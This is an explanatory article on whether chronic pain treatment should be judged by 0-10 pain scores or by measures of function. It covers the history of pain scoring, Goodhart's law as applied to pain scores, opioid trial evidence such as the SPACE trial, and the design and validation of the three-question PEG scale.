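# Function instead of pain scores as the goal of pain treatment

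## What is the difference between a pain score and a measure of function?

A pain score is a patient's rating of how much it hurts, usually from 0 to 10. A measure of function records what the patient can do in daily life, such as walk to the shop, sleep through the night or hold down a job. Clinicians can use either to judge whether a treatment is working. For roughly two decades, pain scores guided much of pain care, above all in the United States, but since the mid-2010s many clinicians, guideline writers and payers have moved towards function. Scores and function often improve together. The disagreement in pain medicine is mostly about the patients in whom they don't, and about what happens to either kind of measure once treatment or money depends on it.

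### Acute and chronic pain

Acute pain, such as that from a fresh burn, a broken wrist or an operation, warns of damage and normally fades as the tissue heals. Chronic pain lasts or recurs for more than three months, though this cut-off is arbitrary. *The history of pain measurement in humans and animals* (Mogil, 2022) recounts that Bonica had defined chronic pain as pain that persists past normal healing time, and that Merskey proposed three months because the field needed a clearer line.

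After surgery, the pain a patient reports is a fair guide to the state of the wound, and opioids (morphine and its relatives) usually relieve it in proportion to the dose. Jane Ballantyne, a pain specialist, and Mark Sullivan, a psychiatrist, contrast this with chronic pain in *When pain is chronic, is a pain score the right basis*, an essay for the International Association for the Study of Pain. Chronic pain does not follow this predictable course, and its strength may be unrelated to the amount of tissue damage or to what a scan shows. Scans can also show degeneration in people who have no pain. A pain physician writing in Scientific American's *The Problem with Pain Scores* cites a review of scans from 3,110 people without back pain, in which 27% of the 20-year-olds and 96% of the 80-year-olds had degenerating spinal discs.

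The tenth revision of the ICD, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diagnoses, scattered chronic pain across chapters and left out several common kinds, such as pain that persists after cancer treatment. *Chronic Pain in the ICD-11* (Barke, Korwisi and Rief, 2022) explains how the eleventh revision, which took effect only in January 2022, put all chronic pain in one place and described it as the result of biological, psychological and social factors acting together.

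### Intensity, interference and function

To get a pain intensity score, a clinician asks the patient to rate the pain from 0, no pain, to 10, the worst pain imaginable. Some clinicians ask about pain at this moment and others about the average over the past week, which can give quite different numbers for the same person. The Veterans Health Administration's *Pain as the 5th Vital Sign Toolkit* (2000), a manual for staff in the US health service for military veterans, includes a script for asking, with an answer for patients who wonder why they have to rate their pain: "There is no pain thermometer." The manual classified scores of 1 to 4 as mild pain, 5 and 6 as moderate, and 7 or more as severe. These cutoffs vary slightly between sources; in *Opioid Use in Cancer Pain Management* (2025), moderate pain starts at 4.

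A pain score works best for comparing one patient's pain on different days. Clinicians interviewed for *A Novel Method for Digital Pain Assessment Using Abstract Animations* (2022) would compare a patient's scores with each other, but never with another patient's. Each patient's 10 is the worst pain they have felt or can imagine, so a patient with a broken little finger and one with a broken femur can both correctly report a 7.

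Pain interference is a different rating, in which patients judge how far pain gets in the way of their activities or enjoyment. Under the ICD-11, a clinician can record intensity, distress and interference, each from 0 to 10. Barke and her co-authors give the example of Paul, a 55-year-old car mechanic whose chemotherapy left him with nerve pain in his hands and feet. He rates the pain's intensity and his distress about it both at 7, and its interference with his activities at 5. He works full hours, partly out of pride and partly because of the mortgage, but he sleeps badly and has withdrawn from things he used to enjoy.

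Paul's working week is part of his function. His 5 for interference is his opinion of how much pain limits his function, which is hard to judge because other things may limit it too. A widower who no longer goes dancing, for example, has to decide how much of that is due to his hip. Function covers anything from coughing and bearing weight after an operation to keeping a job or seeing friends, and grouping patients by function gives different groups than grouping them by diagnosis. In an excerpt from their book *The Right to Pain Relief* (2023) on the medical site KevinMD, Ballantyne and Sullivan note that about 20% of people in the United States have chronic pain, but only 8% have "high-impact" chronic pain, the kind that limits what they do each day.

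Two invented patients show how far pain scores and measures of function can diverge. Ruth and Colin both have chronic back pain that they rate 7 out of 10, and both are off work and in bed for much of the day. After some months of exercise and psychological therapy, Ruth still rates her pain 7, but she has gone back to work and she sleeps. Colin's doctor raises his dose of painkillers until he rates his pain 3, but he is still in bed for much of the day. Only Colin's treatment succeeded by pain score, and only Ruth's succeeded by function. Both patients rated their pain truthfully, but neither result is good. Ruth is still in severe pain and may well want something done about it.

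### How large a change counts

Colin's four-point drop is large by any of the usual standards. Researchers compare such drops with the smallest important change, the least change on a scale that patients would notice and value (also called the "minimal clinically important difference"). The common way to find it is to score the same patients twice and, the second time, also ask whether they are much better, slightly better, the same, or worse. The threshold is the average change in score among those who answer "slightly better". *Measurement properties of pulmonary function measurement and patient-reported outcome measures* (2026), a study of people with several broken ribs, used this method. It also used the smallest detectable change, which is the least change in one person's score that exceeds the scale's measurement error. On a noisy scale, the smallest detectable change can be larger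 than the smallest important one, and then a clinician cannot tell a small but important improvement in a single patient from chance.

IMMPACT, an expert initiative on how to run and interpret pain trials, has a widely used set of bands for changes in pain intensity. *Pain Neuroscience Education and Resistance Training in Women With Fibromyalgia* (2025) reports these bands as a fall of 10% to 20% for a minimally important change, more than 30% for a moderately important one and more than 50% for a substantially important one. A 30% fall is 2.1 points from a starting score of 7, but 1.2 points from a starting score of 4. Colin's score has fallen by 57%, which is in the substantially important band.

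The bands are less certain than they look. *Pain relief that matters to patients* (2017), a review of 37 studies of acute pain, found estimates of the smallest important change ranging from 8 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, and concluded that no single value would be meaningful. The estimates varied partly because people started with different amounts of pain. For chronic pain, estimates range from 12 to 39 points on a 100-point scale, according to a review cited in *Clinical, neurophysiological and neurochemical effects of non-invasive electrical brain stimulation in fibromyalgia* (2025). Measures of function also need such thresholds, and researchers derive them in the same way. For the Fibromyalgia Impact Questionnaire, which covers the effect of fibromyalgia on daily life, the usual threshold is a 14% improvement.

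### How the score became a target

Pain measurement began in the laboratory in the late 1800s, when experimenters applied heat, pressure or electric current to volunteers' skin and recorded how strong the stimulus had to be before it hurt. This worked for pain the experimenter had caused but was of little use for pain that came from inside the body. Mogil credits Beecher as the first major proponent of giving up such instruments for clinical pain and relying on patients' own ratings of relief. *Measuring pain in the twentieth century*, by Noble, Clark and colleagues, dates the simple verbal and numerical scales to the years after 1948 and describes their later use in trials of painkillers. In a trial, researchers compare the average score of patients who took the drug with the average score of those who did not.

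Hospital staff then took up the 0 to 10 scale for patients recovering from operations, where Ballantyne and Sullivan think it may have improved pain control in the first days. The larger step came in cancer care. In the mid-1980s many people were dying in pain that opioids could have relieved, because doctors feared the drugs or the law, or could not get supplies. The World Health Organization responded in 1986 with its "analgesic ladder", in which doctors start with non-opioid painkillers, move up to weak and then strong opioids, and set the dose by the pain intensity the patient reports. Raising the dose until the pain is under control is called titrating to effect. Ballantyne and Sullivan think this was the first time clinicians saw themselves as treating a measured score rather than responding to a person's description of suffering.

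The method suited patients near the end of life. Ballantyne, Kalso and Stannard (2016) argue in *WHO analgesic ladder* that it was a mistake to extend it to chronic pain, which has no end date and often does not respond well to opioids beyond the early weeks or months. In 1996 James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, had urged doctors and nurses to assess pain with the same zeal as other vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. The Veterans Health Administration adopted the idea. Its 2000 manual directed primary care staff to ask for a pain score at every visit, whatever the patient had come in for, and a score of 4 or higher was supposed to trigger a comprehensive assessment and "prompt intervention". Managers also expected to use the scores to track whether pain care was improving across the system.

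That manual did cover function. When discussing what score was acceptable, staff were to explain that zero pain is not always possible and that relief is acceptable if it lets the patient sleep, eat and carry on with regular daily activities. But the part staff recorded at each visit was the 0 to 10 score.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommended numerical pain scales in 2001. Critics later blamed it for encouraging hospitals to prescribe opioids. In *Joint Commission Defends Hospital Pain Standards*, its representative David Baker asked them to reread the exact wording of the standards, which had never required staff to treat pain until the score reached zero. New standards proposed in 2018 tied pain assessment and treatment to functional outcomes. For a hospital patient, that means enough relief to breathe deeply, cough, stand and walk.

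### Goodhart's law and gaming

Economists and social scientists have described what can go wrong when a number is used for this many purposes. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them to control events. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022) quotes his remark alongside Strathern's later and better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which is what most people now mean by Goodhart's law. The law describes a tendency with exceptions, and some measures stay more reliable than others when they become targets. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks that the social scientist Campbell (a different person from the pain specialist) saw the problem first, and gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn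 more, so she starts giving marks for asking questions. The students then ask more questions, many of them pointless, and the number of questions is no longer a good indication of learning.

Colin's case can go wrong in the same way even if nobody cheats. Before his doctor made the pain score the target, patients with low scores were usually doing well. The doctor then found a quick way to lower Colin's score, and his pain may really be milder, but the rest of his life did not improve.

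Gaming is a narrower term that means changing a score without changing the condition behind it, because something depends on the score. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (2019) describes hospital staff who made waiting times look shorter than they were after the government set a limit on them. In pain care, a prescription, a disability payment, a discharge date or a clinic's income might depend on the score, and either the patient or the staff member who records it could change it.

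Many changes in a pain rating are honest, including some that look suspicious. Ballantyne, Kalso and Stannard list mood, stress, expectation, fear and the meaning of the pain among the things that alter both what a patient feels and what the patient reports. Someone who learns that a backache is not cancer may go from 8 to 5 overnight, though nothing in the spine has changed. Ratings also change as patients learn how to use the scale. When a patient rates their pain at 15, the veterans' manual tells staff to explain the two ends of the scale again and ask for another number. If the patient follows these instructions and says 9, the score drops six points without any change in the pain. A first kidney stone may also change a person's ratings by giving them a new idea of what a 10 feels like.

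Mogil mentions that patients have obvious, though not necessarily frequent, incentives to exaggerate their pain or play it down. The veterans' manual focuses on patients who play it down because they fear that pain signals a more serious disease, dread tests and drugs, or want to be a "good" patient. A man who says 3 when he means 6 so that the doctor won't order a scan has gamed the score by the definition above, although few people would call that cheating. A clinician usually can't tell from the chart alone that he misreported his pain.

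Most measures of function share this weakness, because patients fill them in too. Patients supply the interference rating in the ICD-11 and the answers to the PEG, a three-question scale that adds enjoyment of life and general activity to the pain score. The Defense and Veterans Pain Rating Scale, which *Sublingual Buprenorphine/Naloxone and Multi-Modal Management for High-Risk Chronic Pain Patients* (2021) describes, supplements the 0 to 10 number with questions about activity, sleep, mood and stress, but it also relies wholly on self-report. A clinic that switches from intensity to one of these scales is asking a different question of the same person, who has the same reasons to shade the answer. Ruth's employer could confirm that she is back at work, but not how much her back interferes with the job.

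## Is pain intensity the wrong target for treating chronic pain?

Ballantyne and Sullivan made the best-known case against targeting pain intensity in *Intensity of Chronic Pain — The Wrong Metric?* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2015). They argued that doctors should stop judging the treatment of chronic pain by whether it lowers the pain score. They restated the case in an essay for the International Association for the Study of Pain and extended it in their 2023 book. Researchers in Sydney replied in 2016 that treatment reduces pain intensity at least as much as it reduces disability. Studies of opioids and of rehabilitation have since tested parts of both positions.

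Both authors were active in the American fight over opioids. *Should Patients Learn to Live with Chronic Pain?* (Anson, 2015), published on a news site for pain patients, reported that Ballantyne was president of Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, which campaigns against overprescribing, and was advising the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on new prescribing guidelines. Sullivan ran a programme that taught safer prescribing and had also taken personal fees from Janssen, which makes opioids. Anson's summary, that patients should learn to live with their pain, went further than what the two doctors wrote. They objected to using pain scores to guide treatment, and their first paragraph includes the statement that "pain that can be relieved should be relieved."

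### What a high score means in chronic pain

Ballantyne and Sullivan argue that, as pain persists, the score depends less on nociception (the nerve signals that damaged or threatened tissue sends to the brain) and more on emotion and circumstances. They cite brain-imaging studies in which pain that felt the same to patients was at first accompanied by activity in the brain's sensory pain regions, and later by activity in regions that deal with emotion and reward. They also point out that the meaning of a pain matters. Childbirth and hard athletic training can hurt terribly, but people bear them because the pain will end and serves a purpose. Chronic pain has no expected end and no purpose, and a patient who feels helpless about it may express that by rating the pain 9 out of 10. Hearing that effective treatment is on its way can be enough to ease suffering.

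After an operation, a pain score of 8 usually means that the patient needs more painkiller. In chronic pain, a doctor can't choose a treatment from the score alone. A woman may honestly rate her back pain 8 partly because she is frightened and hasn't slept. Her score could reflect worse arthritis, her husband leaving, or being told that her spine is crumbling, and more painkiller is a sensible response to at most one of these.

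### Dosing to the score

Titrating to effect only works with a treatment that lowers the pain score quickly. In their IASP essay, Ballantyne and Sullivan note that only opioids do this for chronic pain. Exercise and psychological therapy take weeks or months, so a doctor who feels obliged to respond to a high score at today's visit will tend to prescribe an opioid. Each dose increase lowers the score, at least for a while, but the score rises again as the patient's body gets used to the drug, and a doctor following the same rule then raises the dose again.

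The patients with the highest scores often have depression, another mental illness, or a history of drug or alcohol problems. The rule therefore directs the most opioids to people who are unlikely to benefit and very likely to be harmed, a pattern Ballantyne and Sullivan called "adverse selection". They wrote that these patients are more likely than others to stay on opioids and sedatives long term, to misuse them, and to end up in an emergency department or die.

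Prescribing figures fit this account. Busse, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Opioids for Chronic Noncancer Pain*, a review of 96 randomised trials, note that more than half of the opioids that American doctors prescribe go to people with a diagnosed mental health disorder. The trials provide little evidence about such people, because 69 of them excluded anyone with a current or past substance use disorder, and 45 excluded people who had a diagnosed mental illness or took psychiatric medication. The prescribing figures don't prove that the pain score is to blame, though. Depression can make pain worse, and a doctor moved by a patient's misery can prescribe an opioid without asking for a pain score.

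Ballantyne and Sullivan also point out that over three decades of freer opioid prescribing in the United States, opioid abuse and overdose deaths reached epidemic levels and the burden of chronic pain did not measurably fall. They accept that ageing, obesity and changes in disability policy explain some of that burden, so it is hard to say how much pain there would have been with fewer opioids.

### Judging treatment by its effect on life

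For chronic pain, Ballantyne and Sullivan prefer multimodal care, which combines exercise, psychological therapy and medical treatment to help people cope and return to activities they value even though they still hurt. Unlike opioids, this care reduces distress and disability first. Pain intensity may fall later, or the patient may come to mind it less. Judged by the pain score, the care would often seem to have failed, as Ruth's did in the example of the two back pain patients. Ballantyne and Sullivan would therefore judge it by changes in the patient's distress, disability and suffering.

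By 2023 they were applying the same reasoning to who needs treatment. In the KevinMD excerpt, they argue that this should depend on the pain's effects, not its intensity or cause. Doctors usually justify treatment by pointing to a disease or an injury, but with chronic pain they often can't find one. They can find out what the pain stops patients doing and weigh that against what the treatment would stop them doing. Paul, the car mechanic with nerve pain after chemotherapy, rates his pain 7 and works full hours, so by this test his claim to treatment depends on his bad sleep and the pleasures he has given up. It is uncomfortable that he would have a weaker claim, with exactly the same pain, if he were more stoical about those losses.

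In their 2015 article, Ballantyne and Sullivan wanted doctors to use several measures of the causes and consequences of pain, rather than replace the pain score with a function score. They added that no numerical summary of these measures would capture what the pain means to a particular patient. For that, they wrote, "nothing is more revealing or therapeutic than a conversation" between patient and clinician. In 2023 they called the PEG an important improvement on the 0 to 10 score, but hoped that someone would develop more personal measures. They also wanted staff to stop asking about pain at flu shots and routine eye tests, where staff have little time to act on the answer.

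A health system can't average conversations to see whether its pain care is improving. Ballantyne and Sullivan concede that the 0 to 10 score made such comparisons possible, but they argue that it also distorted them by implying that the goal was a score of zero.

### The reply from back pain trials

The claim about which outcome improves first could be tested directly. Saragiotto, Maher and colleagues (2016), in *Dispelling the myth that chronic pain is unresponsive to treatment*, quoted the 2015 article as an example of a widespread view in the field that treatments for chronic pain do little for pain and more for disability. Patients were being told to accept their pain and not expect it to improve. Nobody had compared the size of the effects on pain and disability.

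The team searched 143 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews by an international research network, for trials in chronic low back pain that reported both pain and disability at the same short-term follow-up. They found 53 randomised trials with 5,801 participants. Because the trials used different questionnaires, the team expressed each result as a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

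In a congress abstract, Saragiotto and colleagues reported a pooled effect of 0.57 for pain intensity (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.68) and 0.39 for disability (0.30 to 0.48). When they compared the two outcomes within each trial, the effect on pain was larger by 0.20 on average. They concluded that pain intensity should stay a primary outcome in both research and practice, and that the data contradicted the assumption that behavioural and psychological therapies mainly reduce disability.

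Patients' ratings on a 0 to 10 pain scale often have a standard deviation of about 2, so an effect of 0.57 would be a little over one point, roughly the smallest change that many trials count as important. This supports the view of Saragiotto and colleagues that intensity responds to treatment, but Ballantyne and Sullivan, who had written that the best treatments produce no "immediate or substantial" change in intensity, can fairly say that one point off a 7 is not substantial.

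The larger effect on pain (0.57) than on disability (0.39) may partly reflect dividing by different standard deviations. Disability and interference ratings can vary more between patients than intensity ratings do. On a 0 to 10 interference scale with a standard deviation of 2.5, an effect of 0.39 is also about one point.

A bigger problem for the reply is that the 53 trials tested a mixture of treatments, and the abstract has no separate figure for the behavioural ones. The pooled result shows that back pain treatments as a group reduce pain at least as much as disability in the short term, but it doesn't show whether this is true of the coping and acceptance methods that Ballantyne and Sullivan had in mind. Trials of rehabilitation programmes provide more direct evidence on that.

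Ingraham, a science writer who has chronic pain and wants above all to reduce its intensity, reads the reply more strongly in *STUDY: Treatment for pain versus disability*. Ingraham takes the pooled figures as a sign that relieving pain is the shortest path to relieving disability. The figures can't show that, because they are two averages that don't show which change came first or whether the same patients had both.

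Saragiotto and colleagues recommend behavioural therapy as an alternative to opioids, which they call dangerous, and Ballantyne and Sullivan would recommend it too. At the start of treatment, though, Ballantyne and Sullivan would tell a patient that the therapy may help her live better whether or not the pain changes, while Saragiotto and colleagues would tell her that it will probably ease the pain somewhat.

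### Opioids and the score over time

If adjusting doses to pain scores misleads doctors, this should be easiest to see with opioids. Patients taking them should report less pain without living any better. In 2015 there were no year-long trials to test this. Two months later, in a response in the same journal titled *Opioid Prescribing for Chronic Pain*, Alford (2016) agreed that doctors had come to rely too much on opioids, but described the gap in long-term research as "absence of evidence rather than evidence of absence."

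The SPACE trial at the Minneapolis Veterans Affairs health system filled part of that gap. Krebs, Gravely and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function*, randomly assigned 240 veterans to a year of opioids or other painkillers. All had moderate to severe chronic pain in the back, hip or knee despite already taking painkillers, and none was on long-term opioids. One group started on morphine, oxycodone or a hydrocodone combination and could move up to long-acting opioids and fentanyl patches. The other started on paracetamol or anti-inflammatory drugs and could move on to nerve pain medicines, creams and, as a last step, tramadol, a drug with weak opioid effects. By the final quarter of the year, 11% of this second group were receiving tramadol. A pharmacist agreed individual functional goals with each patient, then adjusted the drugs about once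 a month until the PEG score improved and the patient made progress on the goals.

The main outcome, which Krebs and colleagues call pain-related function, was the average score on seven questions about pain interference. They measured intensity with four other questions. Both scales run from 0 to 10, and lower scores are better.

| | Opioids | Non-opioid drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Pain interference at the start | 5.4 | 5.5 |
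| Pain interference after 12 months | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Pain intensity at the start | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Pain intensity after 12 months | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Patients whose interference fell by at least 30% | 59% | 61% |
| Patients whose intensity fell by at least 30% | 41% | 54% |

Interference improved by about two points in both groups. Intensity ended half a point lower on the non-opioid drugs, which was statistically significant but less than the one point the team had set as the smallest important change. Patients on opioids reported an average of 1.8 side effects from a list of 19, against 0.9 for patients on non-opioid drugs. The only other clear difference was in anxiety, where the opioid group did slightly better. Krebs and colleagues link this to the role of the body's own opioids in emotional suffering, which fits the idea that these drugs act on distress as well as pain.

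The SPACE results count against opioids, but they don't show the pattern that Ballantyne and Sullivan feared, in which pain scores improve but patients' lives don't. After a year, pain intensity was lower on the non-opioid drugs, so a doctor who looked only at that score would have chosen them. Interference with daily life gave no reason to prefer either treatment.

The trial provides less evidence about what happens when doctors keep raising doses to lower a pain score, because its staff didn't do that. They adjusted treatment according to the PEG and the patients' goals, and in any quarter fewer than 15% of the opioid group received an average of 50 mg or more of morphine (or its equivalent) a day. Krebs and colleagues saw no deaths and diagnosed no opioid use disorder, though the trial was too small to estimate how often such harms occur. The patients knew which drugs they were taking,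 and the team thought any resulting bias in the ratings would favour opioids.

The review by Busse and colleagues covers many more patients (26,169) and mostly compares opioids with placebo. In 42 trials that followed people for at least three months, opioids lowered pain by 0.69 cm more than placebo on a 10 cm scale. In 51 trials, they improved physical functioning by 2.04 points out of 100. Both averages were below the smallest important changes, 1 cm for pain and 5 points for physical functioning, though pain came closer. Gains in social functioning were trivial, and opioids did not improve emotional functioning or role functioning, which is how well people manage their work and other daily duties.

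This gives Ballantyne and Sullivan some support, since opioids improved pain slightly more than physical functioning. But the averages hide some patients who did well. By the review's estimate, 61% of people on opioids had a noticeable fall in pain, against 49% on placebo, and 55% had a noticeable improvement in physical functioning, against 46%. So roughly one patient in eight had a noticeable drop in pain because of the drug, and one in twelve had a noticeable gain in function. Across six of the few trials that compared doses, higher doses gave no more relief than lower ones, which weakens the case for titration.

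Busse and colleagues also found less relief in longer trials. A more recent review, *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia* (Froentjes, Barrington and colleagues, 2026), sorted 27 trials in chronic back pain and osteoarthritis by length. In trials of up to four weeks, patients on opioids were 42% more likely than the comparison group to have their pain fall by about 30% or more. In trials of 4 to 12 weeks there was no clear difference. In trials of 12 weeks or longer, patients on opioids were 9% less likely to get that much relief, but the uncertainty range (from 27% less likely to 14% more likely) is too wide to conclude that the drugs made things worse.

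Froentjes and colleagues excluded ten trials with a design that drug companies often use. In these trials, everyone takes the opioid for some weeks, only the people who do well on it enter the comparison, and the control group is then taken off the drug. Withdrawal can cause pain, and people can usually tell when they are going through it. In long trials of this kind, opioids did 29% better than the control. Busse and colleagues included such trials, which may be one reason opioids still looked mildly useful after three months in their review.

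The most likely explanations for fading relief are tolerance, in which the same dose does less, and opioid-induced hyperalgesia, in which the drug makes a person more sensitive to pain. Froentjes and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which the drug raises sensitivity, the score goes up, and the doctor raises the dose. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain how a doctor who follows the score faithfully could end up with a patient on a large dose who hurts as much as before. It also suggests that the timing of the score is part of the problem. If Colin reports a 3 a few weeks after his dose is raised, the score reflects real relief, but his doctor can infer very little from it about how he will be in the spring.

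### Do pain and function improve in the same patients?

A treatment could lower pain in half of its patients and improve function in the other half, and both averages would look good. Researchers have to compare the outcomes patient by patient to find out whether pain and function improve in the same people. In the opioid group of SPACE, interference fell by at least 30% in 69 patients, but pain intensity fell that much in only 48, so at least 21 patients improved that much in interference but not in intensity.

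Researchers usually measure the link between changes in pain and changes in function with a correlation. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one change doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that the two move together perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one change that goes with variation in the other.

Seth, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *Physical function estimates change in pain following IIPT among children*, calculated these correlations for 309 young people, average age 16, who had spent about four weeks as inpatients in an interdisciplinary programme at one of two American hospitals. They had physiotherapy, occupational therapy, exercise in water, meditation and cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The programme aimed to get them functioning despite the pain, and staff avoided asking about pain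 repeatedly so as not to draw attention to it. Their average score on a leg function scale from 0 to 80 rose from 36 to 65. Pain intensity, which the programme did not target, fell from 6.8 to 4.0.

The change in pain correlated 0.47 with the change in leg function and between 0.32 and 0.36 with changes in the other three measures, which covered arm function and patients' ratings of activities they had chosen as important. Young people who gained more function tended to have larger drops in pain, but the change in leg function accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in pain relief, and the other measures each accounted for less. Of the 309 young people, 122 had a drop in pain of less than 30%.

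Pain intensity fell by 2.8 points, or 41%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best treatments barely reduce it. But the study had no comparison group, and the participants were young people who arrived in bad shape after outpatient treatment had failed, so some would probably have improved anyway. The data also don't show whether moving more eased their pain or having less pain let them move more.

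In adults the link can be weaker still. *Transforming Musculoskeletal Care*, a 2025 study of a telemedicine service for joint and muscle problems, had pain ratings from before and after treatment for 2,847 patients and found a correlation of only 0.28 between lower pain and better function. A different calculation makes the link look stronger. *Relationships between changes in pain severity and other patient-reported outcomes* covered 254 people with nerve pain after an injury in a trial of the drug pregabalin. For every 2-point fall in pain, interference with daily life fell by about 1.5 points on average, and interference with sleep by 1.6. This is the average trend, and individual patients can differ widely from it in either direction.

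These correlations are rough because two errors pull them in opposite directions. Noise in the ratings makes the link look weaker than it is. But the same person fills in both scales, often on the same day, and someone feeling hopeful that morning may rate both more favorably, which makes the link look stronger. Allowing for this, a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 is too weak for a doctor to infer function from a pain score, but too strong to justify telling patients that their pain won't change.

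### Where pain intensity still guides treatment

Ballantyne and Sullivan still accept adjusting treatment to the pain score for acute and end-of-life pain. In acute pain, the choice of measure may also matter less because pain and function can return to normal together. *A close association of freedom from pain, migraine-related functional disability* examined people who had no functional disability two hours after treatment for a migraine attack. Of those who were also pain-free, 72% reached both states at the same check. Of those who still had mild pain, only 35% regained function at the check when their pain became mild. However, complete relief of a single attack is far simpler than a two-point reduction in back pain that has lasted six years.

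Function is often a poor guide to treating people who are dying. No treatment will get a man in his last week walking to the shop, but his pain is one of the few things his nurses can still change. He may also have goals, such as staying awake for his daughter's visit, that can conflict with a higher dose. But he won't be taking the drug for years, so the fading relief and slow harms of long-term treatment matter much less.

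Researchers have mostly kept pain intensity as well. *Evolution of Outcome Assessment in Chronic Low Back Pain Clinical Trials* (Rocha, Lima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 708 trials published since 1975. Of the 369 published between 2020 and 2025, 70% reported pain intensity and 35% reported disability. The paper describes a marked shift towards broader assessment, and trials do measure disability more often than in the 1980s, when hardly any did. But the share reporting it has fallen from 42% in 1990–2009 to 35%. The 2015 article doesn't seem to have changed what back pain researchers choose to measure.

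American drug approval relies on pain intensity too. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a non-opioid drug that blocks a sodium channel in pain-sensing nerves, for moderate to severe acute pain. In its two main trials, people recovering from a tummy tuck or bunion surgery rated their pain from 0 to 10, and the main outcome added up how far their ratings fell over 48 hours. In a 12-week trial in people with chronic pain from a compressed or irritated nerve root in the lower back, ratings fell by about two points on both suzetrigine and placebo. The agency's September 2025 draft guidance on non-opioid drugs for chronic pain still uses the patient's rating of pain intensity as the main outcome.

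Pain scores are a reasonable measure for a regulator to use. A company that wants to sell a painkiller should show that it reduces pain, and in a well-blinded trial the patients don't know which treatment they are rating. But in a clinic, patients know what drug they are taking and may need to report a particular score to keep getting it.

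## How does the PEG scale work, and does it measure function?

The PEG is a three-question scale that many clinics use instead of, or alongside, a single pain score. One question is about pain intensity and two are about how much pain interferes with the patient's life, and the score is the average of the three answers. It is a partial guide to function, since people who can do little because of pain tend to score high. But the answers are patients' own judgments of how pain affects them, and pain intensity makes up a third of the score, so the score can improve a good deal in someone who is no more active.

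### The questions and the scoring

The pain question is "What number best describes your pain on average in the past week?" Answers run from 0 (no pain) to 10 (pain as bad as the patient can imagine). The other two questions ask how much pain has interfered, over the same week, with enjoyment of life and with general activity, from 0 (does not interfere) to 10 (interferes completely). The PEG score is the average of the three answers, so a higher score is worse. Paul, the car mechanic with nerve pain after chemotherapy, might answer 7 for pain, 7 for enjoyment because he has withdrawn from things he liked, and 5 for activity because he still works full hours, which would give him a PEG score of 6.3.

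Printed versions of the scale differ. *PEG* (Krebs, 2009), a one-page copy on a US government health website, has the end labels for pain under all three questions, so a patient following them would rate enjoyment of life from "no pain" to the worst pain imaginable. A checklist for doctors from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has suitable labels but drops "on average" from the pain question, so a patient could reasonably rate the worst day of the week.

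### Choosing three questions out of eleven

The PEG questions come from the Brief Pain Inventory, which pain specialists and researchers already used widely. Four of its eleven questions are about pain intensity: pain now, and pain at its worst, least and average over the past week. The other seven are about how much pain interferes with general activity, mood, walking, normal work, relations with other people, sleep and enjoyment of life.

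The inventory's eleven questions were too many for primary care, where most people with chronic pain are treated. Goodie, Kanzler and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Chronic Pain in Primary Care Settings Using Behavioral Health Consultants*, cite an estimate that a primary care physician spends an average of 2.3 minutes discussing chronic pain treatment with a patient. In 2009 Krebs, Lorenz and colleagues cut the inventory to three questions in *Development and Initial Validation of the PEG*. Erin Krebs, the lead researcher, later ran the SPACE trial of opioids.

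The team decided in advance to keep at least one question each on intensity, physical functioning and emotional functioning. For intensity they chose average pain, because too many patients gave answers near the top of the scale for their worst pain and near the bottom for their least. A question about pain "now" would have repeated what nurses already asked as the fifth vital sign, and it misses pain that comes and goes.

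For physical functioning, they chose general activity. They decided against work because many patients have no job, and against walking because it doesn't suit people who can't walk or whose pain is in the upper body. For emotional functioning, they chose enjoyment of life over mood because, in their data, enjoyment depended less on whether the patient was depressed. They rejected relations with other people because, in their experience, patients found that question harder to answer.

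These choices made the PEG usable with almost anyone, but they also made it vague. "General activity" may mean a warehouse shift to one patient and getting dressed to another. The scale also leaves out work and sleep, the two things that changed most for Ruth, the invented back pain patient who went back to her job although her pain stayed at 7. Krebs and her colleagues tried a four-question version that included sleep and found that the extra question added little statistically, but that doesn't tell us how much sleep matters to patients.

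### The validation study

Krebs and colleagues tested the scale on data from two existing studies. One had followed 500 primary care patients in Indianapolis with persistent back, hip or knee pain, recruited so that half also had depression. The other had surveyed 646 veterans at clinics in California, 61% of whom reported pain at the time.

The scale's reliability was 0.73 in the primary care patients and 0.89 in the veterans. The measure here is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. For a scale of three questions,

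alpha = 1.5 × (1 − sum of the variances of the three answers ÷ variance of their total).

In the primary care group, the three variances add up to about 21.8 and the variance of the total is about 43.6, which gives an alpha of 0.75, the published figure apart from rounding. Alpha doesn't show whether a patient would give the same answers the next day. The veterans' alpha is probably higher partly because 39% of them had no pain, and someone with no pain will usually answer 0 to all three questions.

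To test whether the score changes when patients' pain does, the team used six-month data from 210 of the Indianapolis patients, all of whom had depression as well as pain. They grouped the patients by whether each reported that their pain was better, about the same or worse.

| Patient's own view of their pain | Patients | PEG at the start | PEG after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 66 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
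| About the same | 83 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Worse | 61 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

PEG scores fell by an average of 3.0 points in patients who felt better and 0.5 points in those who felt about the same. The PEG was as sensitive to improvement as the longer scales of the Brief Pain Inventory, but it did not detect worsening. Scores rose by an average of only 0.1 points in patients who said their pain was worse, and Krebs and her colleagues could not distinguish this group statistically from the unchanged one.

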